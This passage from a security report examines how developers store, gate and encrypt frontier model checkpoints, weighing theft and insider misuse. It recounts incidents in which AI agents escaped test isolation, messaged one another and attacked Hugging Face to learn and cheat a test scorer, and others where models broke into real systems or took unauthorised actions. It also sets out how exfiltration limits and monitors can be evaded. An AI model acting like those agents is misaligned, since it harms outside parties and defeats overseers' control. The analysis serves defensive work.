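| Removable parameters | During or after pretraining, with deletion at the end | All the knowledge learned so far | Matched filtering in small models; ordinary fine-tuning recovered much of the loss in a larger one | Yes, and so does the file of removed parameters added to the final weights |

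### When a thief has two copies

Two checkpoints of the same model can be more dangerous together than either is alone. *Emulated Disalignment* (2024) showed that someone with both a base model and its aligned version can use the pair to undo the alignment. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) found that the checkpoints from before and after unlearning together revealed more of the removed data than the earlier checkpoint alone. A developer therefore has some reason to keep the two checkpoints in each such pair in separate access domains, even if it considers each one well protected.

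### A run with its hazardous knowledge removed at the end

Suppose the developer of the trillion-parameter model did not filter its data. After pretraining, it moves the hazardous biology knowledge into new experts, removes those experts and cleans up the rest of the model, as Jin and colleagues did. It gives the complete version to a few trusted laboratories and sells the reduced version to everyone else. Its storage might then contain the following.

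| Stored item | Size | Hazardous knowledge | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 intermediate checkpoints from pretraining, weights only | 200 TB | Increases during the run | Protect or destroy, unless tests show a checkpoint knows too little to matter |
| Last full training state of pretraining | 14 TB | Complete | Protect or destroy |
| Base model | 2 TB | Complete | Protect or destroy |
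| 4-bit copy of the base model, left over from testing | 0.5 TB | Nearly complete | Protect or destroy |
| Complete model with the new experts | 2.06 TB | Complete | Protect for as long as trusted users need it |
| The removed experts | 0.06 TB | Concentrated here | Protect or destroy |
| Cut model before the clean-up | 2 TB | A good deal | Protect or destroy |
| Hazardous texts used to train the new experts | Small | In readable form | Protect or destroy |
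| Final cut model | 2 TB | Mostly removed | Protect like any other frontier model |
| Signed log of weight fingerprints | Small | None | Keep for audits |

Developers can easily overlook the model saved after the experts are cut but before the clean-up, because the experts are already gone. In the Qwen3.5 experiment, this version still scored 62.9 per cent on the biology questions. Developers also need to test early checkpoints rather than assume they are all harmless, since OLMo 3 reached half of its final how-to score after a tenth of pretraining. Every backup, replica and partner's copy counts as well, and proving that all of them are gone is a separate problem.

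The removal only counts against a thief who can't get any of the other hazardous copies. Say the final model sits in a store with a 1 per cent yearly chance of theft. If the older copies sit behind the same administrator's password, the chance of losing the hazardous knowledge is still about 1 per cent, just as if the developer had removed nothing. If it moves all of them to an offline archive with a 0.1 per cent chance of theft, the figure drops to 0.1 per cent. (This leaves aside the trusted laboratories, whose copies would need equally good protection.)

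Now suppose that the developer moves everything except the 4-bit test copy, which remains on a neglected machine with a 10 per cent chance of theft. Treating the stores as independent, the chance of losing the hazardous knowledge is

1 − 0.999 × 0.90 = 10.1 per cent

If the knowledge were not removed, the final model would be a third source of it, and the chance would be 1 − 0.99 × 0.999 × 0.90, or 11.0 per cent. Moving and deleting the knowledge would therefore lower the risk by less than one percentage point.

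If the developer had filtered its data thoroughly from the first step, the biology would no longer be a reason to protect the checkpoints, the training state and the base model, though they would still be frontier weights. The developer would only have to look for unfiltered sister models and the removed documents. It would not have a complete version for trusted laboratories, but O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could let trusted users connect a filtered model to a database of the missing knowledge. That database would need the same protection as the removed documents.

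## Misuse of internal models without theft

If a developer is running a dangerous model, someone with an account who only wants the model's answers can get them without copying terabytes of weights out of the developer's systems, as a thief would have to.

### How a stored file becomes a service

Before anyone can use a stored checkpoint, an engineer has to reserve enough chips to hold the weights (at least 25 for the trillion-parameter model, or eight for its 4-bit copy) and start a program that loads the file into the chips' memory. The program then waits for requests at a network address and returns the text the model produces. Requests normally pass through a gateway, which checks that each one comes with a valid key, a string of characters that identifies the account. A developer can also use the gateway to log conversations and block dangerous ones.

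The developer then opens the service to the people who need it, such as its own researchers, outside evaluators and contractors who grade answers. It may switch off the filters for them because they interfere with testing. Some of Anthropic's contractors, for example, worked without its filters for biological content.

Once an internal model is running, misusing it takes only an account or somebody else's key. Misuse also produces hardly any traffic. A thousand-token answer is about 4 kilobytes of text, so it would take 500 million of them to match the size of one 2 TB checkpoint. An alarm for large transfers might catch a thief but would miss this kind of misuse. The misuser doesn't need chips or engineers either, since the developer supplies both.

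Unlike with stolen weights, the developer can close the account of the person misusing the model and, if the gateway keeps logs, find out what they asked. The harm therefore depends heavily on how long the access goes unnoticed.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the vendor's account

Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia were among the partners that received Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work in April 2026. Anthropic also said its own staff used the model heavily for coding and generating data.

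On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for a contractor and had permission to use Anthropic's models for evaluation work, according to the extract from Bloomberg's article in Slashdot's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*. The group used this person's access and guessed the model's address from the format of Anthropic's addresses, which it knew from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that helps developers train models.

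Guessing an address correctly should not be enough to gain access. The guess presumably worked because the vendor's environment let anyone with permission to use some Anthropic models use this one too, but Anthropic has not confirmed this.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Bloomberg's anonymous source backed up the story with screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that the group had access. The claim that the group only did harmless things, such as building simple websites, depends much more on the source's word. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the group avoided hacking questions so that Anthropic wouldn't notice it. If so, the group expected Anthropic to watch for dangerous requests but not for unfamiliar users.

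Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its vendors' environments. It had detected no breach beyond that environment, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Tech Brew (2026) relayed a claim that a member of the forum could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. Both could be true, because the same vendor may have had access to several models. Two days after Bloomberg reported that the group had access, Fortune (2026) was still citing that report.

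Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation, so outsiders don't know what the company changed or which of the model's safeguards were running in the vendor's environment.

### The xAI key

In 2025, an employee of Elon Musk's AI company xAI published a working API key on GitHub. The key gave access to at least 60 private or fine-tuned models, according to GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for exposed keys (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025). The models included an apparently unreleased version of xAI's chatbot Grok, a development version called research-grok-2p5v-1018, and some that seemed to have been fine-tuned on data from SpaceX and Tesla.

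GitGuardian's system alerted the employee on 2 March. The key still worked 59 days later, on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. xAI told GitGuardian to report the problem through its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. A few hours later, the code containing the key disappeared from GitHub.

Anyone who found the key during that time could have used the models under the employee's identity, and in xAI's logs this might have looked like heavy use by that employee. There is no public evidence that anyone did. KrebsOnSecurity did not report which safeguards the models had. Some of the models would have been of little use to a criminal. One was called tweet-rejector, which sounds like a tool for a single narrow task.

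Another model was called grok-spacex-2024-11-04. If the name ends in a date, the model was nearly six months old when GitGuardian reached the security team, and the key still gave access to it. An internal model can evidently stay accessible for a long time, whether or not anyone still needs it.

KrebsOnSecurity later reported that someone had accidentally published another private key, which gave access to more than four dozen xAI models.

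### OpenAI's tests and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while taking a test of their hacking ability. Nobody at OpenAI had planned the attack. OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sells, and a more capable internal prototype, which did most of the damage. Only a small number of OpenAI staff used the prototype, for research, and the company never intended to release it.

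OpenAI had reduced both models' refusals of hacking tasks and switched off the classifiers that block such tasks for customers, to measure the most the models could do. It also ran the tests without the standing instructions that tell its products to stay within bounds, and without the second model that reviews risky actions. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company was not monitoring the models' written reasoning in these tests either. The main remaining barrier was the isolation of the test environment, and the models got past it.

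METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside account of the attack on Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two people to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, along with a third from the safety group Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

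OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential details from the report. METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions. A bigger weakness is that METR had to rely on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. The main attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

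A monitoring tool had already flagged unusual activity on 27 June. Responders traced it to the same kind of test, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. When researchers deliberately ask models to break into systems, a real break-in can look like ordinary work, and a dishonest employee could use that confusion to avoid detection.

By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down all work with the prototype's family of models and locked down their weights. On 29 July it found another checkpoint from the family, which had little traffic, and shut that down too. It moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began rekeying them, which normally means encrypting them under new keys.

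OpenAI also began requiring automated monitoring of reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or testing. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved the monitoring.

When OpenAI repeated the test with the standing instructions and surrounding software of its products, the models' tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold. A checkpoint includes neither the instructions nor the software, so an employee who loads an old copy starts without them unless the developer's systems add them automatically.

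### Models in use and models in storage

All the models in these incidents were available for use, and an account or a running test was enough to reach them. To misuse a checkpoint in cold storage, a person needs permission to read the file and chips to run it.

Many researchers at a frontier developer may have both. At the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour, the 25 chips for the trillion-parameter model cost $50 an hour. They would make up 0.25% of a 10,000-chip cluster, which is easy to overlook among hundreds of ordinary experiments. How much an archive adds to the risk of misuse therefore depends mainly on how many people can start an old model without asking anyone and, as with theft, much less on how many files it holds.

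A developer may also think a checkpoint is in storage when it is still running. OpenAI overlooked a running checkpoint for six days during a company-wide emergency, while it was looking for that checkpoint's family of models. A forgotten test version would probably keep running longer when there was no emergency.

Cold storage is still much safer than a running service, and OpenAI treated it that way. It announced that it had locked the prototype away but did not say it had deleted it.

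The incidents are weak evidence about what a malicious insider would do with an archive. Nobody is reported to have loaded an old checkpoint or used any of these models to hurt someone on purpose. None of the models is known to have been fully helpful-only. OpenAI's came closest, but the company mentioned reduced refusals only for hacking.

Outsiders also revealed all three cases. A forum member talked to a journalist, a company that scans for keys found one, and Hugging Face announced a break-in. An employee who quietly queries an archived model leaves no key for a scanner to find, and there may be no victim until much later. The lack of known cases of this kind is therefore only slightly reassuring.

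### Who needs a model that doesn't refuse

Developers can't cut off access to every model without refusals, because some people, most clearly capability testers, need one for their work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes running hacking tests without the released models' safeguards as standard.

Some of the testers work outside the company. One evaluation partner built the tests in which Claude models broke into real systems on four occasions, after a misconfiguration gave the models internet access. One of these incidents, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so outside partners' tests also involve unfinished models.

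Anthropic had trouble finding that incident in its own records. Its first search covered about 141,000 test transcripts and missed it, and the company only came across it while collecting transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A developer can log how its internal models are used, which it can't do with a stolen copy, but with this many transcripts it may not find misuse unless it already knows where to look.

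Government institutes also test models, so that the public doesn't have to rely on a developer's account of its own product. Even a careful, legitimate user can lose control of a model without its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards and deliberately gave it access to the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the model then took a series of unauthorised actions there.

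People who build safety classifiers need a model that complies with dangerous requests. A classifier learns from labelled examples of dangerous and harmless answers, and a model that refuses won't write the dangerous ones. Builders also need a compliant model to test the finished classifier, because if the model itself refuses a request, nobody can tell whether the classifier would have stopped the answer.

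Most of this work requires only the model's answers for a few weeks around a release, so testers and builders can use accounts that expire instead of holding the weights. Only researchers who retrain a model or examine its internals need closer access.

### Fewer refusals for vetted customers

People who defend computer networks often want fewer refusals too. In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), US senators wrote that the company breached by OpenAI's models had to investigate with a Chinese model because American frontier models refused too much of the work. The senators were objecting to government restrictions on American models, so the example suited their argument. OpenAI confirmed in its account that the company, Hugging Face, used its own open-source models. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

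Developers now make separate versions of their models for vetted customers. OpenAI released a restricted model called GPT-5.4-Cyber about a week after Mythos Preview. Anthropic has Mythos 5, which lacks some of the safeguards of the public Fable 5. Vetted customers can therefore get part of what only employees and testers would once have had.

An internal copy therefore adds less risk in the hands of someone who already has such an account. A security engineer who can use Mythos 5 gains little hacking ability from an older helpful-only checkpoint, and may even lose some, because the older model is less capable. The helpful-only copy would still give more help in other subjects. A company that Anthropic has approved for network defence has no reason to get help with a pathogen, and the vetted version may also keep whatever refusals are in its weights.

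A flaw in a public model's safeguards can also unintentionally give ordinary users capabilities close to those of a more restricted model. According to a page from Representative Liccardo's office, Amazon warned the US government in June that its researchers had found a possible way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious this was, but said the warning appeared to have led the government to restrict its models. If the method worked well, anyone with an ordinary account could have had something close to Mythos without an insider's help or a stolen key.

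Vetted access also means many more accounts that someone can misuse or steal. Suppose that each account has a 0.1 per cent chance of this in a year, independently of the others. With 20 internal testers, the chance of at least one case is

1 − 0.999²⁰ = 2 per cent

With 2,000 vetted users it is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ = 86 per cent

These rates are illustrative, and a case involving a vetted version should usually do less harm than one involving a helpful-only model. But the people who got into Mythos Preview needed only one contractor's account.

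Developers can make the helpful-only copies safer by giving some internal users vetted versions instead. For example, a contractor who only checks the quality of security work could use the vetted version, and so could an engineer testing the company's own network. Fewer accounts could then reach the helpful-only model, and the developer could take it out of service once the capability tests and the classifier work are finished.

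## Access controls on stored checkpoints

After a developer retires a helpful-only model, the file remains, and someone will eventually have a good reason to use it again. Access controls must allow this while stopping thieves and dishonest colleagues. RAND's 2024 report describes such controls for each security level. Most are easier to apply to an archive than to a product, because an archived model has no customers waiting for answers.

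### One request for an old checkpoint

Suppose a researcher at the developer of the trillion-parameter model wants to find out when the model began to deceive its graders. She needs to ask an eighteen-month-old helpful-only checkpoint 500 questions and examine its internal state while it answers.

Access control starts with an inventory of every stored copy of a checkpoint. A useful entry gives the copy's location, its training stage, whether it refuses harmful requests, a hash that identifies the exact file, the person responsible for it and the date for deleting it. The controls protect only the copies in the inventory. A thief can take a forgotten duplicate from a shared disk without needing anyone's approval.

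Next she proves who she is with a password and a hardware key, a small device she touches to log in. The key's reply works only for the genuine login page, so an attacker with a fake page can't reuse it the way they could reuse a code sent to her phone. RAND recommends a fresh touch for every sensitive action, or at least for any action more than about a minute after the last one.

Under the principle of least privilege, an account can reach only what its owner needs for current work. A researcher who has logged in must still request access to a particular checkpoint for a particular experiment, perhaps for two weeks. At SL3, all permissions expire unless someone renews them.

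When someone requests access to a checkpoint, a second person reviews the request and the code they want to run. This makes theft by an insider less likely. If 20 people can each copy weights on their own authority, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of turning dishonest in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 2 per cent. If every copy requires two of them, a thief needs a dishonest partner. There are 190 possible pairs, each with a one-in-a-million chance that both members are dishonest, so the chance that such a pair exists is about 0.02 per cent.

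That hundredfold improvement depends on honest approvers reading what they approve. If they approve one request in ten without reading it, a dishonest employee who asks only once has a 10 per cent chance of success, which raises the yearly risk back to about 0.2 per cent and makes carelessness a bigger danger than conspiracy. An attacker who has taken over two employees' computers can also make a request from one and approve it from the other. RAND's remedy at SL4 is to delay changes to the code that protects the weights by at least 24 hours, so that other people have time to notice and block a change made overnight.

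Once a user has approval, a server that holds the weights runs their code and sends back the results, so the user never receives the file. A limit on outgoing data makes it slow to smuggle the weights out disguised as results.

The server logs the user's name, the approver's name, the checkpoint's hash, the code and all data that leaves the server. At SL2, the log has to accept new entries without letting anyone edit old ones. For a helpful-only model, someone also has to read some of the answers, because even a limit of 400 kilobytes (KB) an hour allows 100 answers of a thousand tokens each.

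### From monitored copies to isolated storage

RAND's security levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 must also meet the requirements of the lower levels.

| | SL2 | SL3 adds | SL4 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Servers only, never laptops | A few centrally managed stores, on machines with no less secure uses | Set-ups physically separate from the outside world |
| Extra copies | The developer prevents copies that break the rules or regularly searches for them | Researchers can't make their own; each full copy needs several approvers, including a senior executive | Software and testers inside the set-up keep trying to get weights out |
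| People | Relevant employees, including the whole development team | 100 people at most for output-limited access, 50 for direct access in isolation, 20 for copying | Reliability checks modelled on those for US nuclear weapons staff |
| Outgoing data | Logging of sensitive actions | A limit on one of the permitted interfaces | A hardware limit on all connections, for example 5% of the weights a year |
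| Monitoring | Logs that nobody can edit | Sampling by people and automatic alarms | Hardware that prevents edits; alarms for any unfamiliar behaviour |

SL2 allows many copies as long as each meets its rules. This improves on an unmonitored archive, but searching for copies is an imperfect way to enforce them because a compressed copy will not match the original.

At SL3 even an authorised researcher can't read the weights directly, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. RAND suggests three kinds of interface instead. The most restrictive offers only functions that the security team has reviewed. A function might accept text and return text, or let trusted researchers fine-tune the model without seeing its weights. The review has to be thorough, because even a function that returns only one chosen weight would let a thief copy the whole model by calling it a trillion times. Researchers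 also can't freely choose the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, because they could define a loss equal to a single weight and read off the value.

Another kind lets researchers run any code they like but limits the total output, for example to less than 1 per cent of the weights a year. The third is a room with an isolated network, where engineers can work on the weights freely but can't bring in or take out any device that stores data. It relies on people being unable to carry much of a model away in their memory or on paper.

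For the output-limited interface, RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte (GB) a month for each approved researcher, with a cap of, say, 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher could take 12 GB in a year, or 0.6 per cent of the 2 TB checkpoint. But all 50 accounts together could send out 600 GB in a year, which is more than the whole 4-bit copy and thirty times the 1 per cent target. A developer that uses such quotas therefore also needs a much lower limit on the total output from all accounts.

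SL3 also includes decoys, such as a fake set of weights that sits on a poorly protected server and sets off an alarm when anyone opens it. RAND notes that many experts think decoys are ineffective. Decoys may suit an archive better than a busy research system, since few people have a legitimate reason to browse old checkpoints.

At SL4, the limit on outgoing data moves from software into hardware, such as a cable that can't carry more than a set amount, so even an intruder who controls every computer inside can't raise the limit. All traffic also passes through simple, specialised devices that can't run arbitrary code. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet these requirements, though a more specialised service might.

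For the trillion-parameter model, a limit of 5 per cent a year is 100 GB, or about 25 kilobits a second. That allows roughly 800 tokens a second, which is plenty for a handful of researchers studying an old model, though far too few for a popular product. An archive is therefore the easiest place for a developer to try SL4's strictest measure. However, the developer must calculate the limit from the size of one checkpoint, because 5 per cent of a 200 TB archive is 10 TB a year, enough for five complete models.

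### How long a theft would take

The time needed to send a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A 2 TB checkpoint is 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so at 1 gigabit a second it takes

1.6 × 10¹³ / 10⁹ = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

and at 10 megabits a second it takes a hundred times as long, or 18.5 days. The table applies the same calculation to the smaller files from earlier sections and to the limits in RAND's examples.

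| Limit on outgoing data | Full checkpoint (2 TB) | 4-bit copy (0.5 TB) | Removed experts (60 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 8 minutes |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 13 hours |
| 50 GB a month (SL5, isolated network) | 3.3 years | 10 months | 5 weeks |
| 100 GB a year (SL4, 5% of 2 TB) | 20 years | 5 years | 7 months |
| 400 KB an hour (SL3, output-limited server) | 570 years | 143 years | 17 years |

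A developer at SL5 has to meet both the SL4 and SL5 figures, even though the SL5 figure looks looser, and several people must review anything that leaves the isolated network.

Thieves can shorten these times considerably by compressing the weights before sending them, as the 4-bit column shows. They may also need only part of a mixture-of-experts model, and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. It advises developers to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than the file. On that assumption, the 2 TB checkpoint counts as 200 GB, and SL4's 5 per cent limit allows only 10 GB a year.

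A thief can also get around a network limit by using several connections at once, unless the limit applies to their total. Network limits don't stop someone from walking out with a storage drive, and a drive that holds 2 TB can fit in a pocket. SL4 therefore bans laptops, phones and USB sticks near the protected machines.

A slow connection gives the developer time, which is useless unless somebody is looking. Suppose that monitoring has a 10 per cent chance each day of noticing a theft in progress. If the transfer takes d days,

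P(thief finishes unnoticed) = 0.9ᵈ

At 1 gigabit a second, the thief has a 98 per cent chance of success. At 10 megabits a second, the chance falls to 14 per cent for the full checkpoint but is still 61 per cent for the 4-bit copy. If nobody is monitoring, the thief always succeeds at any speed, so the limit only delays the theft.

Monitoring can easily be slower than that. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its network eight days after the main attack on Hugging Face began. In that time, a 10-megabit connection can carry about 860 GB, more than the whole 4-bit copy. A patient thief can also send so little each day that no single day looks unusual, so the monitoring system has to total each person's transfers over months, as well as everyone's transfers combined. RAND asks for both totals at SL3.

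### The draft standard for SL5

RAND knew of no working example of the specialised hardware it proposed for SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to turn SL5 into something engineers can build. It wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips. It adds these to an existing catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

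The draft puts all SL5 work on a network with no outside connections. The network contains weight enclaves, which are even more isolated areas that hold the most sensitive weights and the machines that work on them. Each enclave stays within one building. No network may link two enclaves directly, so a developer that wants a backup of a checkpoint in another city must send it on an encrypted drive by guarded courier. This restriction would seriously hinder training across several sites but would be only a minor inconvenience for archiving.

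Operations on weights need two authorised people, at least one of whom must be a custodian at SenL-5, the highest of five staff sensitivity levels. Staff at every level fill in a background form modelled on the one for US security clearances. Staff at SenL-4 and SenL-5 are also interviewed, as are their referees. Employees must report foreign contacts at SenL-3, they must also give notice of travel at SenL-4, and at SenL-5 they accept restrictions that continue after they leave the job. The developer repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5.

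Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because a private company can't investigate its staff as a government can. They leave open whether SL5 needs government help with vetting, and whether privacy laws in states such as California would allow the monitoring.

Hardware also limits how much data can leave an enclave, so that the weights stay inside even if every other measure fails. The draft sets no figure and leaves each developer to work one out from the size of its models. According to the draft, the method depends on the weights being much larger than the useful output, and other controls are needed where they aren't. The 60 GB file of removed experts is one such case, because a thief taking 50 GB a month would have all of it in about five weeks.

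The standard is less clear about which archived checkpoints it protects. The strictest rules apply to "covered models", frontier models that pass capability thresholds the developer sets. The draft does not mention intermediate checkpoints, base models or helpful-only models.

A helpful-only version of a covered model should qualify, since developers often measure dangerous capabilities on that version. A base model might not qualify, because it does badly on tests that require an assistant and could score below a threshold that it would exceed after a few thousand dollars' worth of fine-tuning. Each intermediate checkpoint would need its own test, unless a rule treated it like the finished model. The draft lets lower-risk models run outside the enclaves, so a developer could put an untested checkpoint there just because nobody had shown it to be dangerous.

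The standard separately protects research and software that could help an adversary develop comparable capabilities. A late intermediate checkpoint would help an adversary do this, but it counts as research or software only if those terms are read broadly.

### What the controls cost researchers

A researcher with 500 questions to run on a checkpoint would finish sooner with her own copy, because central storage makes her wait for somebody else to load it. If every correction to her code needs a new approval and each approval takes two working days, ten corrections add about a month. A developer could shorten this by approving an experiment once and allowing small changes afterward, but a dishonest researcher could then hide something in a small change.

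The restricted interface is probably the greater burden, because it breaks existing tools. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their internals needs full access to the weights, which none of its three interfaces allows outside an isolated room. Somebody has to rebuild those tools, and the security team has to check them. The draft standard also bans interactive coding (typing a line and seeing the result before typing the next) in a weight enclave. All code has to pass tests and be digitally signed before it runs, so fixing even a typing mistake means repeating both steps.

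Limits on outgoing data are a problem mainly for researchers who study a model's internals. If a trillion-parameter model has 100 layers, and each layer produces 20,000 two-byte numbers per token, the internal record of one token is 4 MB. A monthly quota of 1 GB would then cover only 250 tokens, less than a page of text. The full record of 500 questions and answers averaging 200 tokens each would be 400 GB.

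She can avoid this by analysing the record on the server. If her code calculates one deception score per layer for each question, at 4 bytes a score, the result is 200 KB, which takes half an hour to output at 400 KB an hour. But she has to decide beforehand what to calculate. Researchers who don't yet know what they are looking for would do better in the isolated room, if they can tolerate working without a phone or the internet.

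The inventory, the hardware key and the log take little of a researcher's time by comparison. The inventory also makes some work easier, since a researcher can look up which checkpoints exist without asking around.

### Letting outside auditors study checkpoints in place

An auditor can use the same interfaces, so no one has to send a copy to another organisation and create a new access domain. The auditor would choose a checkpoint from the inventory, submit the tests and take away only the results. RAND's rules allow few alternatives. At SL4, third parties may never access the weights or the protected set-up, so an outsider would have to send requests through the approved interface. The SL5 draft lets visitors into secure areas, but a SenL-5 employee has to escort them at all times and log what they do.

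The auditor needs to know that the developer has loaded the right model. A log of fingerprints made during training, like Liu and Sharma's, would help, because the auditor could compare the stored weights with the entry for that point in the run. The developer would have to sign each entry as it was made and give the auditor a copy. Otherwise, it could later write a log to match whatever it wanted to show. Giving the auditor a copy of the checkpoint inventory in the same way would make it harder for the developer to leave out an embarrassing checkpoint.

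Auditors may also want to keep their test questions secret, so that the developer can't train on them. This secrecy conflicts with logging and with having a second person read the code. The chips that the SL5 draft calls for might solve part of the problem. Each chip could prove to an auditor which approved software it was running, and only that chip could decrypt the questions the auditor then sent, so the developer's staff couldn't read them. Thiergart and colleagues report that current commercial chips don't meet their requirements, and they do not know whether suitable ones will arrive in time.

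Letting an auditor test checkpoints where they are stored protects the weights well, but it makes the auditor more dependent on the developer than a separate copy would. The developer would control the building, the staff and the timetable, and it might also set the scope of the audit and remove details from the report, as OpenAI could with METR. A contract can reduce this dependence by fixing in advance which checkpoints the auditor may test, how much computing time they get and who decides what to remove from the report.

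### Where the industry stands

The anonymous ratings in the Financial Times placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. In practice, developers may meet some requirements of a level and miss others. As recently as May 2025, people at AI companies sometimes kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, according to *Security*, a talk by the Task Force's co-leader (Thiergart, 2025). That would violate even the SL2 requirements.

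Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which it first applied with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, included several of the controls described here. The company listed more than 100 measures, among them two-person approval for access to weights, an allowlist of programs for employees' computers, and limits on outgoing data. It called the data limits preliminary and expected to lower them over time, until it would be very hard for a thief to remove the weights before somebody noticed.

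Critics dispute whether Anthropic met its own standard. About a week before the release, the company narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, including employees who had, or could request, access to systems that process weights. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that this weakened the requirement just before it took effect. Later that year Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably in breach of even the narrower version. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage, he noted, but its models ran in the data centres of other large technology companies, whose staff might be able to reach the weights. Jason Clinton, a senior member of Anthropic's security team, replied that the protections also applied in cloud environments and that the company had made no exceptions.

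Outsiders can't settle the dispute over cloud providers because it depends on unpublished contracts and technical arrangements. Anthropic's standard is documented as not covering insiders, which matters more for an archive. RAND's SL3 is meant to withstand some insiders, but a developer could satisfy Anthropic's standard and still leave an old helpful-only checkpoint exposed to its own researchers.

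OpenAI tightened its controls in August 2026 because it thought a model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its safety policy. On 7 August OpenAI announced isolated testing environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection and encryption of weights, and more monitoring. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

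Eleven days later, many training and testing jobs were still waiting to move to the new environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, and acknowledged that the controls had been costly and delayed its research. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". However, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company paused training for two weeks after that incident to harden its systems. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments in September.

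SL5 is much further off. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice at frontier developers falls short of SL5, and that AI research will probably become automated before anyone reaches that level. The institute hosts the Task Force, so it has an interest in making the work sound urgent, but its view of current practice agrees with the other evidence. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach SL5 and warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources. If so, an archive that keeps the same defences for ten years will gradually become vulnerable to weaker attackers.

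OpenAI's August rules also show how a developer can overlook archived checkpoints. OpenAI applied its strictest safeguards to "workloads", meaning jobs such as training and testing, and a stored checkpoint is not a workload until somebody loads it. The promised protection of weights may well cover stored files, and OpenAI had already moved the checkpoints of the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack to restricted storage. A developer that writes its rules for running jobs would have to decide separately to restrict the stored checkpoints of every older model it keeps.

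## Encryption at rest and the destruction of keys

Access controls protect a checkpoint only while it stays on machines the developer guards. Encryption at rest makes stored files unreadable without the key, so it also protects copies that have left those machines. The developer then has to guard a few thousand bytes of keys instead of terabytes of weights, and the protection depends on how well it guards those keys.

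### A key for the file and a key for the key

Large archives commonly use envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the checkpoint file and a second key encrypts the first key.

1. It generates a fresh data key, a random number of 256 bits (32 bytes).
2. It encrypts the checkpoint with the data key.
3. It sends the data key to a key service, which encrypts it with a master key. The master key stays inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses the key without releasing it.
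4. It stores the encrypted data key next to the encrypted checkpoint and wipes the plain data key from memory.

The archive holds only the weights, encrypted with a data key, and the data key, encrypted with a master key. To read the checkpoint, a server sends the encrypted data key to the key service. The service checks that the account has permission to open this checkpoint, logs the request and returns the decrypted data key, which the server uses to decrypt the weights into memory.

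Suppose an archive holds 200 checkpoints of the trillion-parameter model, at 2 TB each. If one data key encrypted all of them, a programmer who accidentally wrote it to a log would expose 400 TB. With a separate key for each checkpoint, the same mistake would expose only one checkpoint. The 200 keys take up 6.4 KB, so sharing a key would save almost no space. Anyone who has the master key and the archive's files can still decrypt everything. A developer can limit that damage by, for example, using a different master key for its helpful-only models.

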